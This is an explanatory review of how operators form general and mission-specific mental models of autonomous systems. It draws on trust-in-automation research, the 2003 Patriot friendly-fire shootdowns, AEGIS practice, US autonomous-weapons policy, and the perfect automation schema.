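# Operators' mental models of autonomous systems: general beliefs about machines and models of one machine on one mission

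## General beliefs about machines and models of one machine on one mission

An autonomous system is a machine that pursues a set goal and chooses some of its own actions without step-by-step human commands. Examples include search drones, driverless cars and some air-defence systems. People usually still set the goal, monitor the information the machine sends back and decide when to step in. People and machines that depend on each other in this way form a human-machine team, and how well the team works depends partly on what the people expect the machine to do.

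For example, an operator may send a small drone to look for people stranded in a flooded valley as a shower approaches. After years of working with cameras and computers, the operator believes that machines like this do not miss targets. But the operator also flew this drone last week and noticed that it loses small targets in rain. If the general belief is right, a report of "nothing found" means the valley is empty, but if the belief about this drone is right, somebody should look again.

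A general belief is about what machines of some kind can and cannot do, and is held before meeting the machine in question. A mission-specific model is a picture of how one machine will behave on one task under given conditions. Each can influence the other. Someone who is sure that machines do not miss may dismiss a lost target as a fluke, and someone who has watched one drone miss all week may start to doubt drones in general.

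### What a mental model is for

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to explain and predict what the system does. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) applied it to soldiers and robots in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*. A model is useful because a person can run it mentally, which the engineer Jens Rasmussen called "experiments on an internal representation".

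A drone operator running a mental model might notice rain, picture the drone flying its usual pattern at its usual height, recall that small shapes disappear from its images in rain, and conclude that it will cover the whole valley and report nothing, whether or not anyone is there. The operator can then imagine making a lower pass or waiting for the shower to end before committing the drone to either. Researchers call knowledge of current facts, such as the rain, situation awareness. To make the prediction, the operator needs both this knowledge and the mental model, which includes how rain affects this drone.

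Mental models leave out most of the system. People simplify as far as they can without losing much performance, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, and the resulting model can be practical but false. The review cites the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary. The drone operator might similarly think that rain confuses the drone's software, when in fact drops on the lens blur the picture. The operator would then correctly expect trouble whenever it rains, but would not expect it on a dry day when the lens is dirty.

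A team member needs to know about more than the machine. In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, who studied expert human teams, identified four kinds of knowledge that effective teams have. Ososky and colleagues later applied the scheme to robots. The right-hand column below shows how each kind applies to the search in the valley.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | For the drone operator |
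|---|---|---|
| Equipment | How tools work, what they are for, where they fail | The drone loses small targets in rain |
| Task | Procedures, strategies, fallback plans | Search the riverbanks first, and repeat any pass flown in a shower |
| Team interaction | Roles, lines of communication, who depends on whom | The boat crew waits for the operator's word, and the operator waits for the drone's report |
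| Teammates | What the other members know, can do and tend to do | Given a choice, the drone goes where it expects more targets, even in bad weather |

A hammer belongs in the first row only. An autonomous robot belongs in the first and the last, because it has parts that wear out and fail and it also makes choices, which the operator has to anticipate much as one anticipates a colleague's. Ososky and colleagues compare this with working alongside animals, whose handlers generally know what the animal does well and where its limits lie. (People differ in whether they picture such a machine mainly as an advanced tool or as a teammate with something like intentions.)

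### Trust and reliance

A mental model is easily confused with trust and reliance, which follow from it. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that a machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the machine or following its advice. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on the machine, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

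In an online experiment reported in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people played a game in which a simulated drone searched for targets. In each round, the player could let the drone's controller choose the location or give up three points to take over. Half the players believed the controller was a robot and half believed it was another person, but the same software made the choices for both groups. Players who believed they had a human partner reported more trust. But the two groups did not differ reliably in how capable they believed the drone was, or in how much they relied on the controller, measured by how often they let it decide. A difference too small to detect with 400 people may still exist, and the players were risking only points in a game, rather than lives.

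Among players who thought they had a robot, reported trust predicted handovers less well on its own than when combined with their beliefs about the drone and their own preferences. Cautious players were less willing to delegate to a drone they believed took risks, while bold players were more willing. Because the same belief led to opposite behaviour, it is risky to infer a belief from an action alone.

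Misuse is relying on a machine where it is not good enough, and disuse is rejecting a machine that could do the job. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Both often result from poor calibration, where calibration is how closely trust or expectation matches what the machine can do.

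Ososky and colleagues go further and argue that calibration depends more on the person's mental model than on the robot's reliability. A robot that fails often can still be useful to someone who knows when it fails. They propose this without testing it, but it fits the drone, because an operator who knows that the drone is useless in rain can still use it well in dry weather.

### Where each kind of belief comes from

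People form a view of a robot before it has done anything. In *From Tools To Teammates*, Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2011) described people's mental models of intelligent robots as primitive, easily swayed by superficial features and often incomplete or wrong, and attributed this to a lack of experience. Experience with AI is more common now that many people use AI assistants regularly, but it is unclear how much months of using a chatbot teach anyone about a drone.

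Appearance is the best-documented influence. Among the studies that Ososky and colleagues collected, Kiesler and Goetz found in 2002 that a robot's looks changed how reliable people judged it to be. Participants who viewed robots on a computer screen in a study by Sims and colleagues rated those with spider legs as more aggressive than those with wheels, treads or two legs. They also judged vehicles with arms to be more intelligent than vehicles without. Speech also influences what people believe about a robot. People credited a humanoid robot that spoke Chinese with more knowledge of Chinese landmarks than one that spoke English, though this inference makes sense only for a person, not for a machine with a database. Movement alone can have an effect too. Saerbeck and Bartneck had people watch a Roomba vacuum cleaner move at different accelerations and along different curves, and all but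 one described its behaviour in emotional terms.

In each case, people judge one robot using their general beliefs about people, animals or vehicles, and the robot's outward features determine which of these beliefs they apply. The studies measured first impressions, mostly among people with no job to do alongside the robot. They do not show how long such an impression would last through a week of shared work.

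Films, games and toys also add to people's general beliefs about machines, and Ososky and colleagues think that the lifelike machines in them have made people readier to think of a robot as alive. Public messaging affects these beliefs too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video changed which mental capacities people thought the models had.

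Experience with earlier devices also affects how much people trust a new one. Lee and See report a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. An article in The Psychologist describes an experiment by Clare and colleagues in which regular players of computer games over-trusted a deliberately mediocre algorithm unless the experimenters had first primed them against it. The researchers found this only when they split their sample, after priming had shown no effect on performance across all participants, so the result is suggestive at best. People also form some beliefs second-hand. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip set people's initial trust in a colleague they have never met, and they expect the same of machines, though in 2004 they had little direct evidence for it.

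To form a mission-specific model, an operator needs contact with the machine, or at least information about it. A briefing is the easiest source. In a 2010 study that Ososky and colleagues cite, people rated a robot's service lower after it made mistakes, but the drop was smaller when they had been warned about the robot's limits. Observation may also help, and it at least changes attitudes. People reported more trust in a robot teammate they had watched on video than in one they had only imagined, though this result doesn't show whether the viewers could predict the robot any better.

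Practice can show operators where their expectations of a system are wrong. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero and colleagues (2021) had people play a game with an AI partner and found that those who won more often had better estimates of its abilities. Accurate estimates may have helped them win, or better players may have been better at judging the AI. The researchers also concluded that understanding the underlying technology is not enough, and that people need to study how the agent behaves.

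How much operators can learn from feedback depends on what the machine happens to do. Xie and colleagues built four drones, each with high or low capability and set either to take risks or to avoid them. The high-capability drones succeeded in every search in clear weather, 83% of searches in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The low-capability drones succeeded in 66% of searches in clear weather and none in rain or thunderstorms. Players saw the results of five searches, then went through two further kinds of task without seeing any results, and at the end said which of the four types they had worked with. Among players who believed they had worked with a robot, between 52.5% and 70% answered correctly, depending on the drone, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

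The weak, cautious drone was the hardest to identify. It tended to choose the safer site, so it succeeded more often than its abilities would suggest and gave players little evidence of how it would perform in riskier conditions. Among players who thought a human was choosing the sites, 62.5% mistook it for a highly capable drone, in most cases the capable and cautious one, and only 25% identified it correctly.

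People also interpret feedback based on what they already expect. In a 2001 experiment described by Ososky and colleagues, one group used a diagnostic aid that was right every time at first and then only 80% of the time, while another group's aid was right 80% of the time throughout. The first group rated its aid less reliable than the second group rated its own. The researchers took this as a sign that people lose trust easily and regain it slowly. Ososky and colleagues suggest that the participants also couldn't fit the new errors into a model of the aid because nobody had told them what had changed or why.

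### How far the two levels separate

Some evidence suggests that general and specific attitudes differ. Lee and See review research on trust between people, which finds that a person's general trust in others is not reliably related to their trust in a particular partner. General expectations matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and they matter less as the relationship continues. With machines, the link between general and specific attitudes can be counterintuitive. In one condition of a 1993 experiment, people whose questionnaire answers marked them as prone to complacency (checking a machine less than its failure rate calls for) caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people with low scores caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say that this idea needs testing.

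The best-known scheme in this area classifies trust rather than beliefs. In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir distinguished dispositional trust, which comes from a person's character and background; situational trust, which depends on the circumstances of the interaction; and learned trust, which comes from experience with automation. General beliefs overlap with dispositional trust, but a belief such as "drones do not miss targets" differs from a trusting temperament because it can be true or false. Learned trust applies both to machines in general and to one machine on one mission, since it can come from twenty years with other autopilots or one morning with this drone.

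Lee and See's terms are more useful for describing what a mission-specific model adds. Besides calibration, they describe the specificity of trust. Functional specificity means that trust varies between the machine's functions, so an operator may trust a drone's navigation but doubt its camera. Temporal specificity means that trust adjusts to changes over time and in the conditions. Xie's weak drone shows why this matters. If clear weather, rain and storms were equally common, it would succeed in about 22% of searches. An operator who expected that rate in all weather would be calibrated on average but wrong on every flight, too pessimistic in clear weather and too optimistic in rain.

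Gerald Matthews, a psychologist at George Mason University, makes different distinctions. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) mainly contrasts two mental models, the machine as an advanced tool and the machine as a humanlike teammate. It also distinguishes a person's stable predisposition towards one model from the model that is dominant at a given moment. The machine's design, such as a humanlike face or voice, interacts with the predisposition to make one model dominant. The account adapts earlier work, including a 2021 chapter by Matthews, Panganiban and others, "Super-machines or sub-humans?", on what is distinctive about trust in intelligent autonomous systems. Neither distinction matches the one between general beliefs and mission-specific models, because the dominant model can still be very general ("this thing is a teammate"). Matthews and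 colleagues do allow for models of specific systems, which may include the errors a system is prone to. They also say that nobody yet knows whether the dominant model stays the same through a period of teamwork or keeps changing.

In practice the two levels operate together, and there is no sharp line between them. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the general idea of "AI" made people warier of automated decisions, while naming a field of use, such as justice or public health, made them more trusting. "AI in public health" is narrower than "AI" but still much broader than one machine on one mission.

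Experience on one mission also affects what people expect on the next. After the searches, Xie's players did mapping, which needed the same skill at photographing in bad weather, and firefighting, which needed a different skill but again involved choices about risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of the drone's capability changed by an average of 0.14 between searching and mapping and 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of its tendency to take risks showed the opposite pattern, changing by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for firefighting. These differences are small, but they suggest that people carry over the parts of a model that seem to fit. By the third mission, players' knowledge of one drone on one task has become an expectation they hold in advance. The two-level division is therefore best treated as a way of sorting evidence, as none of this work shows that the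 mind stores the two kinds of belief separately.

### How researchers find out what somebody's model is

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Norman distinguished the system itself, the designer's model of it, the user's model of it, and the researcher's model of the user's model. Published studies contain only the last of these. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an LMU Munich review of 88 studies that tried to capture people's models, describes the concept as fragmented and the methods as diverse.

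Prediction questions come closest to testing what operators use a mental model for, which is to anticipate what the machine will do. Xie and colleagues asked their players where the drone would go and whether it would succeed there. Researchers can check such answers against what the machine does, but the answers cover only the situations the researchers thought of. Operators can also be right for the wrong reason, like the operator who blames the software for a problem caused by a wet lens.

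Interviews can reveal that reason, and so can asking people to think aloud as they work, as Gero and colleagues did. Both methods depend on people being able to put their model into words, and Matthews and colleagues warn that people have only limited awareness of it. Concept mapping, which is common in research on teams, turns a person's main ideas about the work and the links between them into a diagram. This makes two people's models easy to compare, but the diagram may not show what a person would predict in a particular case.

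Rating scales are quick and produce numbers, but they lose specific detail. One of the statements Xie asked players to rate was that the drone "is excellent at finding the targets in all weather conditions". A player who has learned that the drone is excellent in sunshine and very poor in rain has an accurate model of it, but no rating on that scale would express it well.

Measuring behaviour avoids the problems with self-report, but workload, stress and fatigue also change what an operator does. So does the penalty for intervening, even when it is only three points in a game. Eye-tracking records show where a person looked, but researchers have had difficulty linking them to what the person was thinking.

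Questioning operators can also change the beliefs being measured. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* gives the example of asking a driver how fast a car can accelerate, which suggests to the driver that acceleration is worth thinking about. The paper adds that asking operators how trustworthy an AI system is may make them more sceptical of it.

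## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

After an accident, investigators can only infer what the operators expected of their machine from its records, the training manuals and interviews with people who already know the outcome. US Army Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the evidence on those shootdowns has the same limits. It is strong on what the system did and what the Army taught its crews, but weaker on what any one operator believed.

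Patriot is the Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. Software sorts the objects the radar tracks into classes, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, largely by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's internal efforts to improve crews' vigilance after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement.

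### Two aircraft in eleven engagements

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an unidentified object heading straight at them. They queried it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which asks an aircraft's transponder for a coded reply, and got no answer. They fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

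The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a crew with a minute might ask a neighbouring unit what it sees, while a crew with ten seconds could do little more than accept or reject what was on the screen.

Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any further launch, so they had units drop their launchers to standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, ten days after the first shootdown, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were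 in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down, killing the pilot.

That is Hawley's 2017 account. According to the 2007 report, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a tactical ballistic missile. If Hawley's more detailed account is right, the software never classified the aircraft, and the launch crew may not have known what they had hit.

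US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of engagements, the figure in Hawley's 2007 report. (The 2017 paper describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, which is inconsistent with the shootdown of the Tornado.) With so few engagements, one more or one fewer mistake would have changed the figure by nine percentage points, so it is a poor guide to how often Patriot would go wrong in another war.

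### The general belief: the system is right

The Army at first distrusted Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, suggested that the logic was too brittle to handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably in these conditions. When the first units received Patriot in 1984, their guidance was not to use automatic mode.

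The 1991 Gulf War changed this. Crews switched Patriot to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, though Hawley writes only of its "seeming success." Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but none of these ended in a shootdown, and the reports seem to have done little to lower confidence in the system.

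By 2003, according to the 2007 report, Patriot's culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with anti-radiation or ballistic missiles. A series of operational tests had shown that the system was prone to misclassifying tracks, but operator training and unit procedures did not include this information. Hawley calls the result a cultural norm of "unwarranted trust in automation".

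The laboratory's study began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". He also described their working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. These methods are good for learning what an organisation teaches and rewards, but they do not measure what an individual believes. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An operator who privately doubted the software might have done the same.

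Any study like this risks hindsight bias, but Hawley had already urged caution about the automatic mode in 1992, in an unpublished paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. Twelve years later, a senior warrant officer who had helped to investigate the shootdowns read the paper and told Hawley that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

### The mission-specific gap: when the system is wrong

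Trusting Patriot's classifications made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which most tracks that look like missiles are missiles and delay can kill people. The Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, wrote in the 2005 public summary of its Patriot review that the system's largely automatic operating protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit such attacks. But in 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

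If every one of those flights had passed in front of a Patriot radar, and the two fatal tracks had been the only errors, the system would have gone wrong about once in 20,000 flights. The true error rate per flight must have been higher, since many aircraft never came near a Patriot. An operator could still fairly have called the system almost always right on the first figure, yet two of the 11 tracks it engaged were false. An operator deciding whether to fire needs to know what share of alarms are false, and this depends on how many real missiles are in the sky as well as on how good the software is. Someone could therefore hold an accurate belief about Patriot in general and still be badly wrong about what an alarm meant over Iraq in March 2003.

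The British board found a gap of this kind in the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had completed their training, but it had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq might have used. A crew who knew this would have had a reason to doubt the anti-radiation missile label, even if they trusted the rest of the system. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

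In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the rush, what returning a launcher to ready would do. Commanders had added the standby arrangement at most ten days earlier because they no longer fully trusted the system. Their general doubt did not prevent the shootdown, because the director misunderstood this particular configuration, and an order meant as a precaution had the effect of an order to fire.

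### Drills, expertise and the attempt at retraining

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited preparation. Crews had practised air battles much as they practised moving and setting up the equipment, by repeating a routine until they could perform it without mistakes. Evaluators then graded them on the routine. Hawley describes the result with a term from the researchers Klein and Pierce, "experiosclerosis", meaning that crews believe they are ready for combat because they are good at the drills. The training may therefore have made operators overconfident in themselves as well as in the machine.

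Staffing made this worse. After 1991 the Army cut the training that operators received and lowered the experience level of its crews, and it tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control van and at battalion headquarters. Hawley concludes that the Army had prepared the ground for automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, before the first launch of the war. (Experimenters have since studied this tendency directly, for instance with a simulated life-support system.)

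In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe what should replace the drills. They distinguish routine expertise, which is enough when the system works as it should, from adaptive expertise, which crews need when the automation is unreliable or the situation is confused. They would keep basic practice, because adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise. But they wanted trainers to start from a proper analysis of the job, set clear performance standards, use qualified instructors and give detailed feedback after each exercise. In the 2007 report, Hawley describes the goal as developing mental models instead of transferring habits.

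The Defense Science Board had asked for something similar in 2004, when it recommended giving operators more awareness and control of engagements and training them on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The surprise is important because a crew who know that an exercise contains a misclassified aircraft will look for one, so trainers learn little about whether the crew would notice it on an ordinary night.

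Hawley and colleagues were not hopeful. They named three roadblocks: the time available for training and the way soldiers moved between jobs, the quality of the air-defence branch's traditional teaching, and trainees' motivation to become specialists. They also listed training for unreliable automation among unsolved research problems.

The Army developed a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 to address many of the faults that the war had exposed. Hawley's team watched a test unit train on it from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. The trainers paid more attention to finishing the schedule than to what people could do afterwards, and spent too little time on air battles, the unit's main task in the test. Hawley also found the standards inadequate, the methods inappropriate and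 the feedback poor. During the test, friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent".

The test unit never really received training in adaptive expertise, so this does not show that such training fails. Hawley and colleagues published their recommendations in March 2006, when the unit's preparation was well under way, and many of the problems they described remained in it. The episode does show that new software did not make up for old training. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new build demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided, but the request to release the software mostly did not address these problems.

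Hawley's 2017 paper reports mixed progress over the following decade. The Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into the training. Instructors now showed trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. But courses were not much longer, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, incidents like those in Iraq still occurred, especially when crews met situations they had not seen or trained for.

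This is the case's most useful result for distinguishing the two kinds of belief. An institution can drop the general belief that its machine is always right, and even teach people to check it, while its crews still cannot tell when to doubt it in a situation nobody has shown them. Hawley's evidence is professional observation, with no published before-and-after scores, so it is unclear how large the remaining gap is.

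### How the Navy uses AEGIS

The US Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry a comparable system, AEGIS, which can also engage targets automatically. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared it with Patriot in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). The difference they describe is mainly between the organisations. The Army tended to trust the automation, while the Navy keeps people in control by default and uses the automatic modes selectively.

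In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how this works on a ship. AEGIS crews write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that tell the system how to treat tracks of a given kind, and they test these rules before relying on them. To write a rule for a particular patrol, the crew have to think about which aircraft and missiles they are likely to meet and how the system will respond to each, so they work out a mission-specific model in advance and put it in writing.

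The comparison has limits, because ships and Patriot batteries differ in their crews, surroundings and threats, and nobody has assigned similar crews to the two practices to see which makes fewer mistakes. In 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* also shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Keeping people in control did not help there, because members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when the ship's system had correctly recorded it as climbing. Researchers discussed the incident widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in two decades of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot. After 2003 the Army did borrow from the Navy. The new build came with a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an AEGIS cruiser, because the Army no longer thought that two people in a van could run an engagement.

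### Were the operators' beliefs the main cause?

There is a good case that operators' beliefs were not the main cause of the shootdowns. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system sent no reply. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have had. The Defense Science Board's summary lists three shortfalls: IFF that performed very poorly, poor sharing of information across the air-defence network, and Patriot's automatic way of operating. Only the last has much to do with what operators believed. Tests had also revealed the classification problem before the war, and the developers had not fully fixed it. It is hard to say what even an expert crew would have done about the Tornado with less than ten seconds, no IFF reply and poor communications.

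Technical failures explain why the false tracks appeared and why nobody corrected them in time, but the operators' expectations help explain why the tracks led to launches in both shootdowns. If the British board is right that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado, a crew who expected false alarms and waited a little might have saved it. A tactical director who knew what "ready" would trigger could have prevented the second launch, even with the same software, interference and radios.

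The two explanations also overlap. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known weakness in classification, and never tested whether they could. Developers were therefore relying on crews to catch the software's mistakes, but the crews trusted it not to make any. Hawley traces the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army's board concluded that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and considers the board's conclusion plain hindsight bias.

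After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units launched nothing more in that war, but Iraq had also stopped firing ballistic missiles, so these events do not show how much each cause contributed.

### What US policy asks of operators

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) presents the January 2023 version as the first major update. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and required annual reviews after that. The update was still "pending" on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous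 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and was due by 3 September. A later revision may therefore have changed the 2023 provisions.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training, doctrine and tactics for "the system in question", so general instruction about automation is not enough. The military departments must make sure operators and commanders understand how a system's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are under realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes with it. The controls and displays should be easy for trained operators to understand.

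The part about limits under realistic conditions comes closest to asking for a mission-specific model. If the Army had applied it in 2003, crews should have learned that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and practised with many friendly aircraft in the sky. It is less certain that the requirement would have helped the tactical director, whose problem came from a change made during the war. Its effect also depends heavily on how the services check that operators understand the system. Hawley says that air-defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined, and that officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The Pentagon discloses little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether practice has improved.

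The debate in 2026 has mostly been about other safeguards. In a letter of 12 June to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and asked how the new text would prevent it. None of his six numbered questions is about what operators will learn about their systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. It also calls for other changes, including changes in training.

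A Senate panel has approved a bill that defines "appropriate levels of human judgment." According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require weapons to allow operators to supervise and stop them, supply adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they select targets. A display of the batteries' firing mode might have helped the tactical director in 2003, if the director also knew what a launcher in that mode would do once it was ready.

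## The belief that automation does not make mistakes

Before the Patriot shootdowns, psychologists had named a belief much like the one Hawley saw in the Army's air-defence units. They later wrote a questionnaire to measure it in individuals. They called it the perfect automation schema, a schema being a ready-made set of expectations that people apply to new cases. It is the general belief that automation performs almost without error and that a machine either works or is useless. Someone who holds this belief would be expected to trust an untried machine too much, then lose trust too quickly after it makes a mistake.

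### Where the idea came from

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, proposed the schema to explain a puzzling result. Nearly 275 students at Cameron University took part in one of three experiments on a visual detection task, with help from an automated aid or another person. In questionnaires, they rated the automated aids more favourably than the human ones. But during the task, they tended to rely on themselves and were more likely to reject help from a machine than from a person.

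Both results make sense if the students expected machines to be perfect. They would rate a machine highly in advance and judge it harshly when it fell short, while a person's mistake would not surprise them. But the researchers inferred this belief from the mismatch between ratings and behaviour, and other explanations are possible. For instance, students may find it easier to ignore a machine than a person.

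In a follow-up, *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base. The students considered the automated aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it unless they had an explanation for the errors.

Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a more direct comparison, an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol. Participants worked through 14 scheduling problems with advice from a computer or a person, and received bad advice halfway through. After the error, use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's advice fell by only about 5%. Participants had reported trusting both advisers equally at the start, so higher expectations of the computer cannot explain why they were less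 forgiving of it. The belief that a machine either works or doesn't is a more plausible explanation.

### How one failure can affect two operators differently

To see why the two parts of the schema need separating, suppose two operators are about to use the search drone from the flooded valley, and both expect it to find nearly every target.

Operator A thinks the drone has a fixed success rate but isn't sure what it is. A's estimate follows a Beta(19,1) distribution, which works like a record of 19 successes and one failure. Its mean is 19/20, or 0.95. If the drone now misses a target, A adds one failure to the record, and the mean falls to 19/21, or about 0.90.

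Operator B thinks a drone is either sound, in which case it succeeds 99.9% of the time, or broken, in which case it succeeds 50% of the time. B is 95% confident that this one is sound, so B's expected success rate is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.97. When the drone misses a target, B has to consider which kind of drone was more likely to do that. A sound drone misses once in a thousand attempts and a broken one misses every other time, so by Bayes' rule:

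P(sound, given a miss) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04

B is now almost certain that the drone is broken, and expects it to succeed only about 52% of the time.

| | Expected success at the start | After one failure | After ten more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Operator B | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Both operators update correctly given their prior beliefs, and if asked beforehand how often the drone succeeds, they would have given nearly the same answer. The last column shows that B's trust could recover completely and even overtake A's. But B would have to keep using a drone that seems no more likely to succeed than to fail, and many operators would switch it off and never see the ten successes.

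The example also suggests why explanations helped in the 2003 experiments. If somebody tells B that rain hid the target, B can consider a third possibility, that the drone is reliable except in rain, and need not dismiss the drone as unreliable.

### Measuring the belief

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire for the schema. People rate how much they agree with each statement on a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements measure high expectations, such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." Others measure all-or-none thinking, such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

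In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. People with higher all-or-none scores lost more trust after the aids made errors, while high expectations did not predict the loss. Scores for all-or-none thinking and high expectations were only weakly related. Merritt and colleagues concluded that they may reflect two separate beliefs, and that all-or-none thinking is closer to what researchers had meant by the schema.

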